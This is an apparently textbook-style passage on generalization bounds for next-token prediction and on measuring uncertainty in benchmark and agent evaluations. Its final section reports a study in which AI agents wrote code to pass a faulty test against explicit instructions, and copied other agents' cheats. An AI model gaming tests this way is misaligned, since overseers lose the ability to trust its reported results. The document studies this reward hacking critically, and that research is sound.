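Lotfi and colleagues calculated bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models on Amber, a corpus of about 1.2 trillion tokens from web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. They used published versions with weights rounded to 2 bits and compressed the files further with gzip. For comparison, guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token. The size terms in the table are illustrative and assume a range of 21.6 bits and exactly 2 bits per weight.

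| LLaMA2 model | Size term, 1.2 trillion tokens (bits) | Size term, a billion documents (bits) | Published token-level bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 1.4 | 48 | 4.28 |
| 13 billion weights | 1.9 | 65 | 4.51 |
| 70 billion weights | 4.3 | 150 | 6.39 |

The last bound, 6.39, is probably a mistake. In a fuller table, Lotfi and colleagues give 6.14 for the same model and 6.40 for its chat version. The error rates they list beside 6.39 also match the chat version.

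A bound of 4.28 bits corresponds to a perplexity of about 19, against 32,000 for guessing uniformly. No earlier bound of this kind covered models that people used. The bounds are worse for the larger models. These models have lower average losses on Amber, but having ten times as many weights multiplies the size term by about $\sqrt{10}$, which outweighs the improvement. Getting the smallest model's size term below 0.1 bits would take about 226 trillion tokens.

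Running the models on all 1.2 trillion tokens would have taken too much compute, so Lotfi and colleagues estimated the average loss from a random sample of 10,000 tokens. Because the loss has a range of 21.6 bits, allowing for sampling error adds about 0.26 bits to each bound.

They also checked whether a simpler model could explain the bounds for GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights. A Markov chain of order $k$ predicts the next token from the last $k$ tokens, using counts of what followed them in the corpus. They compared such chains with versions of GPT-2 trained on contexts of the same length, using a corpus of 9 billion tokens on which random guessing gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

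| Earlier tokens visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for GPT-2 (bits) | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Bound for Markov chain (bits) | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |

The chains do better with contexts of one token or none. At higher orders they need a separate count for every sequence that occurs, so the file grows. The bound of 22.4 bits exceeds the largest loss the chain can have, which is 18.9 bits because Lotfi and colleagues smoothed the chains by 10%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the longer chains, which were trained on only a million tokens, in which few four-token contexts occurred more than once. More data would have lowered their losses but also lengthened their files.

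### Contexts that never occurred

Like the martingale law behind it, the theorem gives no guarantee for contexts outside the corpus. The program that recognises its training documents satisfies the theorem, because the left side averages only over contexts in the corpus, and the program predicts well in all of them.

Some users only need predictions for contexts that appeared in the training data. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and change a few of its amino acids. Lotfi and colleagues trained models on about 908,000 families of human antibodies and obtained bounds between 1.62 and 2.41 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing uniformly among 29 tokens.

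They give two arguments that, for language, the bounded quantity is still informative about generalization. The first is that next tokens are diverse. Using LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true distribution, they found that the next token remains quite uncertain deep into a document, with average entropy as high at position 768 as at position 128. A model that had only memorised which token followed each context would therefore do badly on newly sampled tokens.

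They also report that the average conditional loss correlates with performance on other language tasks. They estimated this loss for four GPT-2 models on contexts from Amber, again drawing next tokens from LLaMA2-7B, and found a correlation of 97.9% with published accuracy and 99.1% with published perplexity.

The argument from diversity is sound, but it rules out only memorising the next token. The correlations are weak evidence about new contexts. They come from four models whose size and quality rise together, so almost any sensible measure of quality would correlate with the results. GPT-2 was also trained on a different corpus, so most of the Amber contexts were presumably new to it. The comparison is therefore between tests on unfamiliar text, and it does not test whether results on familiar contexts carry over to new ones.

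The bounds are a less reliable guide to a model's quality than the quantity they bound. In an appendix, Lotfi and colleagues report correlations of about 99% between their bounds and downstream results for three sizes of GPT-2, all trained in a heavily compressed form. But when they only rounded the weights of the ordinary models, the bounds rose with model size, from 7.61 to 8.50 to 10.47 bits, even though the larger models are better.

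The compression itself is a better reason for optimism. Fourteen billion bits for 1.2 trillion tokens is about 0.012 bits per token, too little to store the corpus. A model this small can predict well only by using regularities, and regularities usually hold in new text too. In an experiment that fits this explanation, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas and on random sequences of the same numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner than the structured ones. This evidence makes it implausible that the model works by recognising its training documents, but it does not bound the loss on new text.

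Held-out text gives a much tighter guarantee than compression. For a fixed model tested on a million tokens it did not train on, the earlier margin is 0.027 bits, with no size term. The compression bound is still valuable because it shows that training on a corpus could not have badly overfitted the next tokens.

### New sequences need an assumption

To bound the loss on new contexts, we have to assume something that connects them to the old ones. Yüksel and Flammarion (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, assume that a Markov chain of order $k$ generates the tokens. The learner picks the model with the lowest average loss from a class whose scores are bounded and change gradually with the input. (A model's scores, or logits, are the numbers it converts into probabilities.)

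They find that the error on the contexts in the sample falls at the best possible rate as the number of tokens grows. The error on new sequences has an additional term that depends on how fast the chain mixes. A slowly mixing chain can behave like the two coins that someone rarely swaps, where a short sample nearly always shows only one regime but half of all new sequences start in the other.

Their rates depend on the complexity of the model class and need not grow exponentially with $k$. If we instead count what followed each context, the growth is exponential, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible contexts of length two and 125 trillion of length three.

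Whether mixing is necessary again depends on the target. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) considers a forecaster who sees $n$ steps of a chain with $s$ states and must predict the next step of the same sequence. The best achievable excess loss is of order $\frac{s^2}{n}\log\frac{n}{s^2}$, even though the chain may mix arbitrarily slowly. With 100 states and a million steps, allowing such slow mixing increases the loss by a factor of roughly 5, ignoring constants.

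The abstract of Wharton's talk *Next-Symbol Prediction Without Mixing* gives the intuition that "a chain that moves at a glacial speed is easy to predict". Its next state is almost certainly its present one, although the data reveal almost nothing about the other states. A model continuing a long document is in the forecaster's position, while one starting a new document is in the position that Yüksel and Flammarion describe.

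In *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) bound the Rademacher complexity of a whole class of transformers, the networks behind current language models, while allowing for dependence between tokens. The bound depends on the number of sequences, the maximum sequence length and the number of parameters.

### A language in which every document has its own topic

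A single Markov chain has no room for topics that last. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, build them in. Each of $m$ independent documents first draws its own hidden context function $h$. Every token is then drawn with probability

$$P(X_{t+1}=w) \;\propto\; \exp\big(g(\text{last } r_1 \text{ tokens})\cdot\phi_1(w) + h(\text{last } r_2 \text{ tokens})\cdot\phi_2(w)\big).$$

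The function $g$ is the same in every document and represents ordinary usage, such as that "nice" can follow "the weather was". The function $h$ represents the topic, which might make "beer" more likely in a story set in a bar. The vectors $\phi_1(w)$ and $\phi_2(w)$ represent token $w$ in $d_1$ and $d_2$ dimensions, and similar tokens have nearby vectors.

This is a richer version of the two-coin process. The learner must find $g$ from many documents, and it must also learn how to infer a new document's $h$ while reading it. For documents of $T$ tokens, a vocabulary of $W$ tokens and a suitably sized transformer, the excess loss is at most, up to constants and logarithms,

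$$\frac{W}{m} \;+\; m^{-\frac{2\beta_1}{2\beta_1+d_1r_1}} \;+\; T^{-\frac{2\beta_2}{2\beta_2+(d_2-1)r_2}} \;+\; W^{-\frac{2\beta_2}{d_2-1}},$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure the smoothness of $g$ and $h$. Kong and colleagues measure this excess against a forecaster who knows $h$.

The term $W/m$ is the error from learning where the tokens lie, so the corpus needs many more documents than the vocabulary has tokens. The power of $m$ is the error from learning $g$, and the power of $T$ is the error from inferring $h$ from one document. The power of $W$ arises because a finite vocabulary leaves gaps between tokens, and it is usually negligible.

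More documents do not help infer the topic of a new one, and longer documents do not reduce the first two terms. If $d_2 = 3$, $r_2 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the topic term is $T^{-1/2}$, and halving it requires documents four times as long. If the topic function depends on the last four tokens, the term is $T^{-1/5}$, and halving it requires documents 32 times as long.

The proof constructs a transformer that infers $h$. An attention layer, which lets each position take in information from others, collects the last few tokens at every position. The next layers remove the influence of $g$. Another attention layer then compares the latest tokens with every earlier passage in the document and averages what followed those passages, giving more weight to similar ones. This is called a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The forecaster of Györfi, Lugosi and Morvai used only exact repetitions of the last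 $k$ bits, while this one also uses near matches. The exponent of $T$ comes from the best compromise between accepting only close matches, which leaves too few passages to average, and accepting loose ones, which brings in irrelevant passages.

The theorem covers training on only the last token of each document. This makes the $m$ predictions independent, so the theorem doesn't address dependence between training examples, and its training rate is in terms of the number of documents. Kong and colleagues leave open whether using all the tokens would speed up learning $g$.

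Their language is also much less predictable than real text, as they acknowledge. The scores have a fixed limit $M$, so no token can have a probability above $e^{2M}/W$. With $M = 2$ and a vocabulary of $W = 50{,}000$ tokens, this is about 0.1%, so even a perfect model would have a loss of at least 9.8 bits per token. LLaMA2's loss on Amber is around 3 bits per token.

The rates are slow in high dimensions. With $d_1 = 1{,}000$, $r_1 = 4$ and $\beta_1 = 1$, a billion documents would shrink the power of $m$ by only about 1%. Kong and colleagues note that faster rates are possible if $g$ has a simpler structure, for example if its inputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

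### What a longer context costs

A longer context gives a model more information, but it also makes each loss depend on more of the sequence. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, study this effect with $m$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens from a process with finite memory. The model sees the last $\rho$ tokens, and its scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. The gap between its expected loss on new sequences and its average loss is, on average over training sets, at most

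$$\big(2B(1+2\rho)+\ln W\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\, I}{2mT}},$$

with losses measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

The mutual information $I$ between the training data and the trained model replaces the model's file size, and can't exceed that size in nats. The quantity $\tau$, a version of the mixing time, is 4 for independent tokens and about 28 for the earlier coastal weather model, which therefore needs about seven times as much data for the same bound.

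The factor with $\rho$ appears because one token influences up to $\rho+1$ losses, its own and those of the next $\rho$ tokens. Kavian and colleagues can remove this factor by treating the last $\rho$ tokens as one state and using the mixing time of those states, which is longer. For independent tokens, a state takes exactly $\rho$ steps to be completely replaced, so context contributes a factor of $\sqrt\rho$ instead of $\rho$.

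Even the improved bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Suppose $\rho = 128$, $B = 10$, $W = 8{,}000$ and $I$ is a million nats, which is equivalent to a file of only 180 kilobytes. For independent tokens, the original bound needs about 53 trillion tokens to guarantee a gap below 1 nat, and the improved one needs about 215 billion.

Their experiments test only the direction of the effect. They trained small transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple stories, with contexts of 2 to 128 tokens. Longer contexts lowered both training and test loss, but training loss fell more, so the gap between them widened. On ETTh2, which contains hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, test loss fell from about 0.82 with 2 past values to about 0.73 with 32, then rose slightly. The gap meanwhile grew from about 0.07 to 0.17. A separate analysis found no reliable benefit from more than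 about 24 hours of history.

These results agree with the theory but do not rule out other explanations. Training ran for the same number of steps at every context length, so models with longer contexts may have processed each training token more often, which would also widen the gap.

### From one token to a whole passage

Most of these guarantees cover predicting one next token after a real context. When a model writes a passage, it continues from its own earlier tokens, and its errors can accumulate. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no model in the class matches the true distribution, next-token training can produce a model that is worse than the best one in the class by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence.

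Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a more favourable result for passages of $k$ tokens. With a large enough model, next-token training produces continuations that no test of limited complexity can distinguish from real ones. The required model size grows only polynomially with $k$ and does not depend on document length. The result does not cover how much text a developer needs.

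### Which assumptions does real text break?

The table compares the bounds on next-token loss.

| Result | Assumption about the text | What counts as data | What the result bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-level compression bound | Independent documents | Documents | Expected loss on new documents |
| Lotfi and colleagues | None needed for the inequality | Tokens | Loss on fresh next tokens after contexts in the corpus |
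| Yüksel and Flammarion | Markov chain of order $k$ | Tokens, with an extra mixing term for new sequences | Error on old contexts and on new sequences |
| Li and colleagues | Dependent tokens within sequences | Sequences, with an effect of their length | Gap for a class of transformers |
| Kong and colleagues | Independent documents, each with its own topic function | Documents for shared usage, tokens for the topic | Excess loss on the last token of a new document |
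| Kavian and colleagues | Independent sequences from a process with finite memory | Tokens divided by a mixing time | Average gap on new sequences |

Documents are not really independent, because web pages contain text copied from each other. The token-level inequality still holds, but its guarantee is less informative. If a corpus contains every article twice and the true distribution takes all earlier text into account, the next token in the second copy is almost certain. A "fresh" next token is then almost always the same token, so for half of the corpus the theorem only compares the model's loss with itself. Copies weaken the document-level bound and the results for new sequences more directly, by reducing the number of independent documents.

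Finite memory is doubtful too. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, which suggests that any adequate Markov chain would have an order of thousands of tokens. If a document keeps its topic to the end, like the library book, mixing fails altogether and only the documents are independent of one another. For the 7-billion-weight model, the size term is then 48 bits again.

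The assumption of bounded scores is less restrictive in some results than in others. Yüksel and Flammarion, and Kavian and colleagues, assume a limit on the model's scores, which a developer can enforce by clipping them. Kong and colleagues assume a limit on the language itself, which requires every next token to be hard to predict.

All the results for new sequences also assume that future text comes from the same distribution as the corpus. Developers often depart from this assumption on purpose, for example by adapting a model for chat. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat version of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA2 has a bound of 4.54 bits on Amber, against 4.28 for the original, which they describe as a loss of generalization in next-token prediction. But these bounds apply to text distributed like Amber, which differs from the text people send to the chat version.

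## How uncertain is a loss or benchmark score measured on sequences?

A model's loss on held-out text and its score on a benchmark are both sample averages. The standard error of an average is its standard deviation over repeated draws of the test set. With a large test set, the average lies within two standard errors of its expected value about 95% of the time. Evaluators often estimate the standard error as $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ individual losses or scores. This naive formula works if the observations are uncorrelated. But tokens in one document share a topic and an author, and questions about one passage are all affected by its difficulty, so their losses or scores may be correlated.

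### The design effect

Suppose that a test set consists of independent clusters of $m$ observations, and that any two observations in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. Each of the $n$ observations has $m-1$ partners in its cluster, so $n(m-1)$ cross terms in the variance of the average equal $\rho\sigma^2$ and the rest are zero. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_n) = \frac{1}{n^2}\big(n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

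The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The correlation $\rho$ is also the share of total variance that lies between clusters.

Take 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with $\rho = 0.02$ between the losses on any two tokens of a document. The design effect is $1 + 999 \times 0.02 \approx 21$, so the million tokens count as about 48,000, and the naive standard error is too small by a factor of about 4.6. Again, longer documents would hardly help, because no document is ever worth more than $1/\rho = 50$ independent tokens. (The earlier martingale margin for held-out tokens needs no such correction, because it concerns the contexts in these documents and not new documents.)

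Clusters of questions are smaller, but the correlation within them is often higher. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, with ten questions on each of 100 passages and $\rho = 0.3$. The naive standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/1000}$, or 1.45 percentage points. The design effect is 3.7, so the 1,000 questions are equivalent to about 270 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.8 points.

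The correction can matter most for safety tests, which often generate many prompts from a few templates. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 independent prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful answers is below 0.3%. If the prompts come from 50 templates, with $\rho = 0.5$ within each, they count as about 95 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the rate rises to 3.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends this kind of correction but calls it a first-order heuristic, since the design effect describes only the variance.

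### Clustered standard errors

Real clusters differ in size, and nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula from the social sciences that avoids both problems. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of cluster $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall average, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

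Within each cluster, we add up the scores' deviations from the average and square the total. The deviations mostly cancel if the scores are unrelated, but add up to a large total if the scores rise and fall together. The formula needs many independent clusters, because with only a few it tends to underestimate the uncertainty.

Miller applied it to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each of 250 questions in ten languages. The last column of the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors.

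| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Questions count as about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,800 |

The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28. Miller concludes that the error bars Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension benchmarks are probably too narrow.

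Correlation also reduces the effective sample size of newer benchmarks. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied which people language models name in their answers. It collected 20 answers to each prompt, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so its 2,400 answers count as only 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on 5,180 questions about industrial maintenance, all built from 116 rules. It reports a correlation of 0.896 within rules and an effective sample of about 130 questions. This probably overstates the problem, because its own intervals, calculated from the accuracy on each rule, are only 3.2 times wider than intervals that treat the questions as independent. That corresponds to about 500 independent questions. A correlation of 0.896 would require accuracy to vary nearly twice as much between rules as those intervals imply.

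In other data the clusters are too small to matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) notes that people who vote between models' answers on the website Arena rarely reuse a prompt, so grouping the votes by prompt changes little.

The correlation also depends on the quantity being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) scored the sentences of 946 documents and estimated the share of scores below a cutoff. When it sampled whole documents, 1,000 sentences gave about as precise an estimate as 320 independent sentences for a cutoff that 80% of scores fall below, and as 620 for one that 95% fall below. So no single effective sample size for a dataset applies to every estimate.

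### Averaging over tokens or over documents

Most developers report loss per token, which is the total loss divided by the total number of tokens. Another option is to average the loss within each document and then average over documents. If $N$ is a document's length and $D$ its average loss, the two averages converge to different values,

$$\frac{E[ND]}{E[N]} \quad\text{and}\quad E[D], \qquad\text{which differ by}\quad \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,D)}{E[N]}.$$

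Suppose half the documents have 200 tokens and a loss of 4 bits per token, and half have 1,800 tokens and a loss of 3 bits per token. The loss per token over the whole corpus is 3.1 bits, but the average of the documents' losses is 3.5, and collecting more data won't close the gap. The loss per token is the right figure for calculating the compressed size of a corpus, while the average over documents better describes the loss a user should expect on one document picked at random.

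The choice of weighting can change a ranking. On *DiagnosticIQ*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when every question counts equally (76.6% against 75.3%), but behind it when each of the 16 equipment types counts equally (70.8% against 72.1%).

Unequal lengths also increase the design effect for the loss per token. In the formula, $m$ has to be the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen token, $\sum_c m_c^2/\sum_c m_c$. In the example this is 1,640 tokens, although the average document has 1,000. In the 946 documents of *The Exceedance Design Effect*, it is 26.4 sentences, compared with an unweighted average of 14.8.

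A document-level bootstrap handles documents of unequal length automatically. The evaluator draws as many documents as the test set has, with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores gives a 95% confidence interval. *GatedV* (2026) does this with 2,000 repetitions and divides the total loss by the total number of tokens each time, so the interval is for the loss per token.

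### One unbroken series

Some test data have no clusters to resample. A sensor produces one long series, and developers often join test documents into one stream and lose the boundaries. The block bootstrap cuts such a series into blocks of consecutive observations and draws whole blocks with replacement, which preserves the dependence within each block.

The blocks have to be long compared with the range of the dependence, but there must still be many of them. For 10,000 points from the earlier autoregressive series with $\varphi = 0.9$, blocks of 10 miss most of the correlation and give a standard error about 38% too small, while blocks of 100 give one about 5% too small.

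An evaluator can also estimate the long-run variance directly from the covariances $\hat\gamma_k$ between observations $k$ steps apart:

$$\hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(1-\frac{k}{L+1}\Big)\hat\gamma_k, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\hat V/n}.$$

The cutoff $L$ is essential because, without the weights, the sum over all possible gaps is exactly zero for any data, since deviations from the sample average sum to zero. A cutoff of 99 corresponds to blocks of 100. This method is faster than the bootstrap when the score is a plain average. Both methods fail if dependence lasts longer than the block or the cutoff, as it does with long memory.

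Two recent papers on language models resampled blocks. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared models on consecutive batches of Wikipedia text and found that resampling blocks of five or ten batches widened its intervals by at most 9%. This small increase does not show that the tokens were nearly independent, because each batch already averages over many tokens and comparing two models removes the difficulty they share. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) used 1,280 blocks of 8,192 tokens and warned that dependence can extend across blocks, for example when one book fills several of them.

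### Two models on the same items

Evaluators usually want to know which of two models is better. If both models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference should come from the difference on each question. The variance of that difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B),$$

and the covariance is usually positive, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models.

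In the example with 100 passages, suppose a second model has the same standard error of 2.8 points, and the errors in the two scores have correlation 0.7. The standard error of the difference is 3.9 points if we treat the scores as unrelated and 2.2 points if we pair them. Pairing therefore makes a gap of five points 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.3.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference. In the worked example, two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with correlation 0.5. Miller finds that pairing cuts the variance by a third and that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, but the arithmetic contains a slip. By Miller's own formulas, pairing halves the variance, and 727 questions are enough to detect the gap 80% of the time.

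Resampling can also preserve the pairing. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) compared tokenizers on 47,384 held-out documents and, in each repetition, used the same resampled documents for both models, so the difficulty of each document cancels.

Comparing models on the same prompts does not always remove the need to account for clustering. *Who Gets Named* argues that clusters make comparisons between models more precise when every model answers every prompt. This is true of difficulty that the models share, but if one model is consistently better on certain prompts, the differences still cluster. On *DiagnosticIQ*, a paired test of the top two models gives a p-value of 0.15 when it treats the questions as independent and 0.51 when it compares accuracies rule by rule, and neither is evidence of a real gap.

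### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a task, and running it again can give a different result. The variance of its score has two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from variation between runs of the same task. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the larger population of similar questions. Repeated runs reduce the error in both, but they cannot reduce the part of the error in generalized accuracy that comes from the choice of questions.

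Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Over ten runs with the same setup, the gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Scores still varied when the models always chose their most likely token, because small numerical differences made the runs diverge, often within the first 1% of their tokens. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

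One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 tasks are independent draws from a larger population, the standard error of a single run is 2.1 points, and about half of its variance comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to 0.5 points for the agent's score on these 500 tasks, but only to 1.6 points for its score on the population.

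Some agents are much more consistent from run to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's Astra model five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. Astra received full credit for 42 tasks in all five runs and for six tasks in none. More runs would add little precision, but with 50 tasks the standard error for the wider population of tasks is still about 4.7 points.

When a benchmark has only one task, the sample size that matters is the number of runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead between 28% and 44%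 of the time. The standard error from testing on a million flights was only about 0.0005 per score, so it reflects almost none of this variation.

Many agent benchmarks have several levels of clusters. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 15 mobile apps, each with a set of scenarios. Each scenario has many configurations, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. In their simulation, 95% intervals that resampled only the attempts contained the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling configurations raised this to 56%, and resampling all three levels raised it to 95%.

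They also show that the usual interval fails with few attempts. If an agent succeeds three times out of three, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. With three attempts, the usual intervals contained the true rate only 25% of the time. Wilson intervals, which keep a positive width in such cases, contained it close to 95% of the time.

### A different population

Each of these methods estimates how much a score would vary if we drew another test set from the same source. They can't account for a change of population, because the test set contains no information about one.

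D'Oro and colleagues give an extreme example. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a model's successful attempts at OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and wrote a script that repeats them without looking at the screen. The script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data and the appearance of each app, a script made in the same way scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. Even a correct error bar for the script's OSWorld score would not have helped predict its performance elsewhere. Similarly, the intervals they report for their own benchmark treat its 15 apps as fixed, so they do not cover performance on new apps.

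Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured the effect of a more ordinary change. They had agents tune the program on flights from 2005 and 2006, then tested the results on a million flights from 2007. The tuned programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code, and the larger model's advantage over the smaller one also shrank.

### Agents that see one another's work

Repeated runs are independent only if the agents cannot influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Writing code just to pass that test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it. In each network of 256 agents, one agent always cheated, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared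 with 2% of the others.

Agents in the same network are therefore a cluster, but Vaid calculates the intervals in the figures as if they were independent. The figure for the networks has 764 agents per bar, which amounts to only four networks after excluding the 65 agents in each whose behaviour Vaid had fixed. For a cheating rate of 30%, 764 independent agents give a margin of error of about 3 points. If agents in the same network had a correlation of 0.05, the 764 would be equivalent to about 73 independent agents, and the margin would be more than 10 points.

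The choice of problem mattered even more. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so we can infer little from the networks about how often cheating would spread on other problems.

The evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating is stronger, because much of it comes from experiments in which agents saw a prepared record instead of live teammates. When the record labelled a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% copied it. These agents could not affect each other, and Vaid compared agents working on the same problem. To estimate how often whole networks cheat, an evaluator would have to run many separate networks on many problems and count networks instead of agents.
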